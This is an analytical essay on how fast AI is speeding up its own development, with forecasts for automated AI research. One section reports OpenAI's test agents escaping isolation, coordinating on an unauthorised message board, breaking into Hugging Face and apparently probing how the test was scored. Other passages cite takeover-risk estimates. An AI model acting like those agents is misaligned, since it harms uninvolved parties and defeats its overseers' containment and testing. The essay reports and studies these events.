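METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

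Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how its training methods had improved, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR relied on this information and on the interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

After seeing the data, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some members disagreed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Before seeing the data, it would have been surprised to find much acceleration. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends partly on growth in computing power, so METR reasoned that a company could speed up substantially only by greatly increasing some other input.

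The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

Anthropic's main public evidence of a speedup is AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

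Unreleased models contributed to this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR dated each one by when most employees got access. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 times, the figure in the Haiku system card, to 1.9 times. People who follow only public releases see an acceleration after the models have already been helping Anthropic's researchers.

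### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may well have kept increasing its training compute, but a steady increase would explain only steady progress, not an acceleration.

This also means the rest of Anthropic's research must have sped up by more than the overall figure. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and that half continued at the same pace. For total progress to rise from 1 to 1.9, progress from better methods and data would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, making it 2.8 times as fast.

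The acceleration may also have causes other than AI assistance. Anthropic has hired many people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but describes this guess as subjective and very uncertain.

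Nearly all of this speedup comes from AI helping people rather than replacing them. According to METR, AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the core work of training models, but researchers had seen "signs of life", which hinted that this might soon change.

### Calculating the progress multiplier

The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's pace today with its pace a year or two ago. It isn't a progress multiplier, because some of the increase would have happened without AI. The increase is 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of it, AI added 0.72 to the old pace of 1, which makes the multiplier about 1.7.

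The same calculation with other values shows how uncertain this is:

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

This method treats the old pace as the pace Anthropic would manage today without AI, which is only roughly right. Hiring and other changes would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one without more help from AI, which makes the multiplier 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. But AI already gave researchers some help before October 2025. If it made progress 5% faster then, the pace without AI today would be about 1.13, and the multiplier would again be about 1.7.

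Staff could be getting far more than 1.7 times as much done even if the multiplier is only 1.7. Suppose again that larger training runs account for half of the earlier progress. To raise overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, AI would have to make the other half 2.4 times as fast. Staff would need to get 2.4 times as much done if research depended on their work alone, and almost six times as much if it depended equally on their work and on a fixed supply of experiments.

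That range includes the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, so METR's assessment is consistent with that gain but doesn't confirm it. The answer depends on how much experiments limit research, which nobody has measured well. On the least favourable of these assumptions, a twelvefold gain in output would produce a multiplier of about 2.2, which is higher than METR's central figures imply but well within its uncertainty. METR considers the surveys and interviews consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

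### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the benchmark result look too certain because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's wider judgement of 1.3 to 3 therefore rests partly on evidence other than AECI, much of which is not public.

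Another problem is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny says METR considered two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

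The lower figure fits better with the steady growth of the ECI since 2024. The two indexes also seem to measure somewhat different skills. Todd could not get a clear explanation of why, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index (AECI) contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's (ECI) depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding and agent tasks are closer to what AI research requires, so AECI may be the better indicator of the feedback loop, but it is a worse guide to AI's general abilities. It also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on more and more of its benchmarks.

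METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months, and an average over the whole year would partly hide that rise. It also saw signs that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

There is good evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the pace has doubled. The 80% share is a judgement by people who saw data that others cannot check. A multiplier of 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, but it may not apply to other companies.

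### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. It warned that the public would have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

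Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on X the same day. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

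His argument is consistent with premise 2, since methods that spread from one developer to another can amplify progress across the industry. But it applies much better to technical methods than to summary figures. A competitor would learn little from knowing how METR arrived at 80%, unless the calculation revealed which methods had worked. Only Anthropic and METR know whether it would have.

The blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, though he would have preferred fewer. He thinks METR has a stronger case than it had permission to publish, and he wants Congress to ask for the full report. He may be right about the stronger case, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The Indian Express reports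 that other commentators called it contradictory for a company that warns about fast AI progress to be speeding it up. This criticism of Anthropic's conduct has no bearing on whether METR's estimate is correct.

METR disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

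### Whether the speed-up will grow

The rise in Anthropic's pace could be a one-time increase rather than the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. METR looked for bottlenecks to further progress and found no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders cannot judge how close any of these limits might be.

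The finding led some people to expect AI milestones sooner, and thezvi writes that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He had expected this kind of acceleration, but it surprised others, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

The companies have also tended to publish low figures. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two.

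The next few models should help show whether this was a one-time speedup. If AI's contribution has stopped growing, AECI should keep rising at roughly its current rate, or more slowly as ideas get harder to find. If the feedback loop is getting stronger, the rate should increase again without faster growth in training compute or staff. Outsiders could tell only if Anthropic kept publishing scores for its unreleased models, along with the dates when its employees began to use them.

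## How quickly new capabilities change the world outside the laboratories

Premise 3 is that new capabilities spread beyond the laboratory quickly, so governments and other organisations have to decide faster too. Faster research does not guarantee this, because a company can double the pace of its research without changing anything outside its own offices. Forethought argues for a strong version of the premise, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. So far, most of the economy has changed slowly, but in computer security a new capability can have worldwide effects within hours.

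### The case for a century of progress in a decade

Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start by estimating how fast the supply of AI researchers could grow. Each year, running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper, and developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

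Even 25-fold annual growth in AI's contribution to research hardly matters while that contribution is very small. If AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers do, it will contribute about a quarter as much after one year of such growth and about six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat the turning point as human parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. They think AI will probably reach parity within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

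They then calculate how much research a century of progress would need. Their growth model, like the one for software, allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. It implies that total research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold in ten years, which means nearly doubling every year. They compare this with two scenarios for the decade after parity:

| Growth per year after human parity | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
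|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on r being above 1. The paper later gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but fivefold annual growth for ten years gives about ten million-fold. Both figures are far above 600. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI reaches parity, unless people agree to slow AI down.

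### The assumptions behind the estimate

The gap between 600 and ten million leaves room for large errors. For example, researchers might duplicate one another's work so much that λ in the growth equation is only 0.5. If human research effort would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, matching a century of that research in a decade would then take about a 25,000-fold increase in effort. The conservative scenario still provides 400 times that.

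The estimate is much more sensitive to whether thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs laboratory equipment and physical work, and that some experiments, such as drug trials in people, are hard to speed up. They allow for this by requiring ten times as much growth in research effort, but the factor of ten is an assumption.

The result can change depending on how much thinking contributes to research compared with experiments. If the two contribute equally and the number of experiments never grows, ten million times as much thinking raises research effort about 3,200-fold, which is still enough. If thinking contributes only 30%, research effort rises about 126-fold, which is too little.

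MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They also point out that the estimate is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology might make enough to compensate.

This last reply defends the estimate but weakens its link to premise 3. A century of progress in weapons would require many urgent decisions from governments, while the same amount of progress in mathematics might require few, so a government can't tell from the average alone how much faster it has to act.

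The argument also depends on AI reaching parity, which having more copies doesn't guarantee. A million copies that all lack the same skill still need people to supply it. In October 2026, AI at Anthropic was still mostly helping researchers rather than replacing them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended research.

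### AI as normal technology

Even if AI did produce a century of discoveries in ten years, people would still have to put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor make this the centre of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will change society through the same slow stages as earlier inventions. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software in slides for a World Bank talk:

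| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Build products with them | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Learn what the products are good for | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | Reorganise work, industries and laws | Software tailored to each person |

Adaptation takes the longest. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan gives the example of steam-powered factories switching to electricity. Early attempts brought little advantage because owners installed electric power in buildings designed around one large central engine. The benefits came after owners redesigned their factories, a change separate from any improvement in electrical technology.

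Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. The evidence for or against their view is therefore how much people use AI and what they use it for, not whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough.

Access to AI is a poor guide to how quickly new capabilities change the world outside the laboratories. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan's slides include an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

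A better product can remove delays in early adoption, but removing many of the delays in adaptation requires other people's agreement. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT switch to reasoning automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. OpenAI could not change a hospital's procedures or a country's liability law in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this thesis while taking recursive self-improvement more seriously. In their 2025 guide, they argued that a self-improving AI could not overcome obstacles outside its own design, though they admitted in a note that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework was correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement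 occurred. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

By November, Kapoor and colleagues were founding a research organisation to study the obstacles and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will determine how fast the world changes. They criticise AI executives who predict a compressed century for ignoring organisations and regulators. The same criticism would be only partly fair to MacAskill and Moorhouse. They discuss experiments and equipment at length, but their estimate covers how fast people could develop technology, not how long they would take to adopt it.

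In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the word "normal". The writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This disagreement is about the size of the change and gives no reason to expect it sooner.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

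The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses the figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), as does the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). At half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years for half of firms to be using AI. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so it could happen sooner. But the survey counts any firm that uses AI, including those that have hardly changed how they work.

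In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. The survey shows that companies can adopt agents quickly without earning more from them, though earnings may rise later because companies usually pay for new systems before they benefit. The fast growth in AI developers' revenue is consistent with this, because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain.

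Software development should be one of the easiest fields for AI to affect, since the product is digital and programmers were early users. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

If activity rose by the full 180%, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding and produced 1.3 times as many releases. We would expect roughly this result if coding made up a quarter of the work behind a release, and tasks such as design, testing and deciding what to build made up the rest. Programmers might also be making each release larger, or writing software for themselves that they never release. But faster coding doesn't give people more time to try new software.

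These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability turns into economic change slowly. They don't show that the change will take decades, because they cover only a few years, and agents that can complete long tasks appeared only recently. If agents learn to do the other work behind a release, such as testing, the gap between coding and releases could close much faster than factories adapted to electricity.

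### The Hugging Face attack

Computer attacks skip most of these stages. An attacker needs a capable model, a computer and a connection to the target. The target's owner doesn't have to buy, learn or agree to anything.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. An independent investigation by METR, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

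The attack lasted three days, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then acted to contain them. The public did not get a full account until late August.

The incident is a problem for one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which gives society time to act in between. In this case, the harm occurred during a test, before any customer was involved. They could reply that OpenAI failed to contain the test, and that outside limits on AI systems are what they recommend. That is a good reply, but it means that the limits must be ready before developers know what a model can do.

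### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the public learned of two serious flaws that AI had helped find in the programming language PHP. The security company Wiz estimates that PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Wiz found them independently weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

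The companies told PHP's developers about the flaws privately, and volunteers prepared a fix for release on Wednesday 21 October, but details leaked the day before. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline, and the US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect vulnerable systems. The French authorities asked local governments to take their sites down, and the Paris police site was among those affected. Dozens of British and Finnish government services also went offline, according to KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026). The security company Cloudflare recorded tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes, and millions by Thursday.

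The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. In Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, Wiz says that one researcher with AI did in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. Wiz sells security products and may be inclined to make the discovery sound dramatic. But two teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other, which suggests that AI had made them easier to find. Criminals with similar models might therefore have found them before the fix was ready.

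Attackers were quick to exploit known flaws even before they had AI. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they began exploiting a flaw in React, a widely used web technology, within hours of its disclosure. AI's main effect may be to make such emergencies more common. The Korea Times reports that the number of software flaws found in 2026 was on track to roughly double the previous year's record. Even if each emergency leaves officials as much time as before, they will have to handle more of them at once.

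Attackers also have an advantage because one group with a working method can attack thousands of websites, while the operator of each site must adopt the fix separately. After the React disclosure, the number of vulnerable internet addresses fell from 77,664 to 28,964 in two days. Most operators reacted very quickly by the standards of the Census figures, but more than a third of the addresses were still exposed.

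AI helped the defenders too. They had almost two months to prepare the PHP fix because the people who found the flaws kept them secret. If developers give defenders early access to new models, defenders could find and fix more flaws before attackers learn of them. How much time website operators have would still depend on whether anyone leaked the details.

### Drug trials, driverless cars and factories

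Progress is slower when the only way to find out whether something works is to try it in the physical world. The essay *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and took three hours to become better than any human in history. Waymo's cars had been in development for about 20 years and, when the essay appeared, still could not carry passengers on freeways or in snow. AlphaZero could play its next game immediately, but Waymo had to test each stage on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

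Medicine has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospital systems meant to predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and Prospect reports that these systems often fail in critical real-world use. A tool can look accurate on past records and still be of little help to a doctor treating a patient. AI might find promising drugs much faster, but researchers still have to test each one in people and wait for the results.

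Some of this delay isn't biological. Kapoor and colleagues object that discussion often stops once people identify clinical trials as the obstacle. They ask whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could review results differently. Reforms like these could shorten the delay by years, but somebody has to design them, test them and get them approved.

Factories are slow to build, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to change. They argue that once robots can build factories and more robots, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. People would have to build the first advanced robots, so growth would start gradually. Robots would also have to become much cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 as production expanded. That took almost half a century, so AI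 would have to make the process many times faster before factory building put governments under the kind of time pressure they faced over PHP.

### Which decisions have to become faster

Premise 3 holds for decisions about capabilities that can do harm through a computer, without anyone else's cooperation. Before testing its agents, a developer has to decide what they can reach. It must also decide whether to give defenders a new model before everyone else. Once a serious flaw becomes public, a government or company may have only hours to decide whether to shut down a service. In each case, an organisation that studies the new capability before it starts to draw up a response is likely to be too late.

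The premise is much weaker for decisions about employment, drug approval or industrial policy. AI research could double in speed without companies reorganising or patients recovering twice as fast. Officials in these areas can usually learn by watching early adopters. If their own reforms take years, they may still need to start early, but because of that delay rather than a sudden change in the world.

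AI might quickly work out how to make a weapon, but people who want one would still need materials, equipment and time to build and test it. A developer may therefore have to restrict access to dangerous knowledge as soon as a model can provide it. Controls on materials and equipment can work for longer because they apply to building and testing, which are slower.

Slow adoption can also make the urgent decisions harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models because of procurement and confidentiality rules. If a government agency needs a year to approve a new model, it must spend that year using older tools to defend itself against attackers who can use the new model from the day of its release.

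## Why accelerating progress is hard to forecast

A short calculation supports premise 4, that nobody can forecast the timing well. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes about seven doublings. That would take 20 months at the 89-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2024, 28 months at four months per doubling, and 47 months at METR's 207-day figure for models since 2019. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total drops from 28 months to about 21.

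The answer also depends on which horizon the forecaster is waiting for. This table shows how many months the same four growth patterns need to reach three different targets from 16 hours:

| Target | 207 days per doubling | Four months per doubling | 89 days per doubling | Four months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 23 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| One working year | 47 | 28 | 20 | 21 |
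| 100 working years | 93 | 54 | 40 | 30 |

All four patterns fit much of the same past data. METR's two figures differ mainly in their starting year, and the two four-month patterns are about five weeks apart after three doublings. METR could not detect a gap that small, because its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered nearly four doublings.

Nobody has established how long a time horizon AI needs to automate coding. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that it can complete 80% of the time. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether AI could take over a company's coding with an 80% horizon of one month, or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. He expected each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length,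 which would make the horizon infinite. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, his model's date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent AI models brought it back to 2030.

### AI 2027 and the later dates of December 2025

When the AI Futures Project changes a forecast, it explains which assumption was behind each change in date. It uses three main milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

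The group became widely known in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within a year. The year in the title was earlier than the team's median forecasts, the dates by which they gave an event a 50% chance of having happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during work on the scenario. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

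In December 2025, the group released a new model with much later dates. Using Eli Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly like this:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
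| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

The group acknowledges that improvements to the model changed its forecast dates more than new evidence did. The old model did not properly allow for ideas getting harder to find. It assumed that if AI doubled research effort, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers.

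The new model's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2030, but Lifland put his own at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of taking until after 2085.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the changes mainly to METR's revised task set and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo had thought progress would probably slow, but the fast trend continued. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which shortens ten doublings by 15 months.

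He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement required the change. At four months per doubling, this moves his forecast about six months earlier.

In August, the group added two methods that don't require choosing a horizon. One extrapolates revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

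This method depends on the current uplift, which nobody knows. If it was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same calculation gives September 2027. If it was 1.2, near the top of the range in METR's second trial with developers, the date is May 2029.

After weighing all three methods, the forecasters arrived at these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

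| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They were somewhat encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

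### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was only as likely as not to arrive before 2029. Lifland had expected one in about 2030, according to a statement that thezvi quotes.

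Many things influenced the change, but METR's report was the biggest single cause. The group calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
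|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The first method assumes that AI keeps gaining this skill at its recent pace, without accelerating further. The last method gives an earlier date partly because it includes the effect of more automation. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. This moved the predicted date later, because typical simulations that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been growing even faster.

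Most of the methods give 2027, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. Its staff reported the uplift, its models rated its automation levels, and METR studied its progress. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are too high, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, and they were not sure why the August model had been wrong.

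### Matching milestones before comparing dates

Other forecasters give much later dates, but often for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed the dates below in July.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
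| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

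The Metaculus dates are hard to compare with the others. Metaculus's earlier milestone consists of a few specific tests, including one based on an old video game. Its later milestone requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, and an AI could take over AI research long before it can do that.

The Institute's milestone is close to TED-AI, and if anything slightly easier, because it requires AI to beat very good professionals rather than match the best, so definitions don't explain the gap between 2050 and the late 2020s. The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a similar date of 2047. However, the survey took place months before METR's report, and the question required most of the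 panel to agree that AGI existed, which might happen some time after it arrived.

Wording can also change a forecast greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI academics described by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to automate every occupation. An AI that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions more than it reflects AI itself.

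Some forecasters give a probability without a clear milestone. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65%, after keeping it at 50% since 2001. His revision followed a series of results in mathematics and physics, some of which nobody had yet checked independently.

### What Paul Christiano predicted in November

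Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had earlier argued that AI would take off slowly. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he gave several much more alarming estimates on different questions.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year if development did not slow. That estimate is close to the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put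 the risk of takeover over an period not limited to a year at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member gives mathematics as one reason for his view. He says AI brought more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning could follow, because the two fields are similar and companies are investing heavily in automating AI research, but he accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. These differences matter because AI researchers may have to wait for an expensive experiment, while mathematicians can often check a proof with software.

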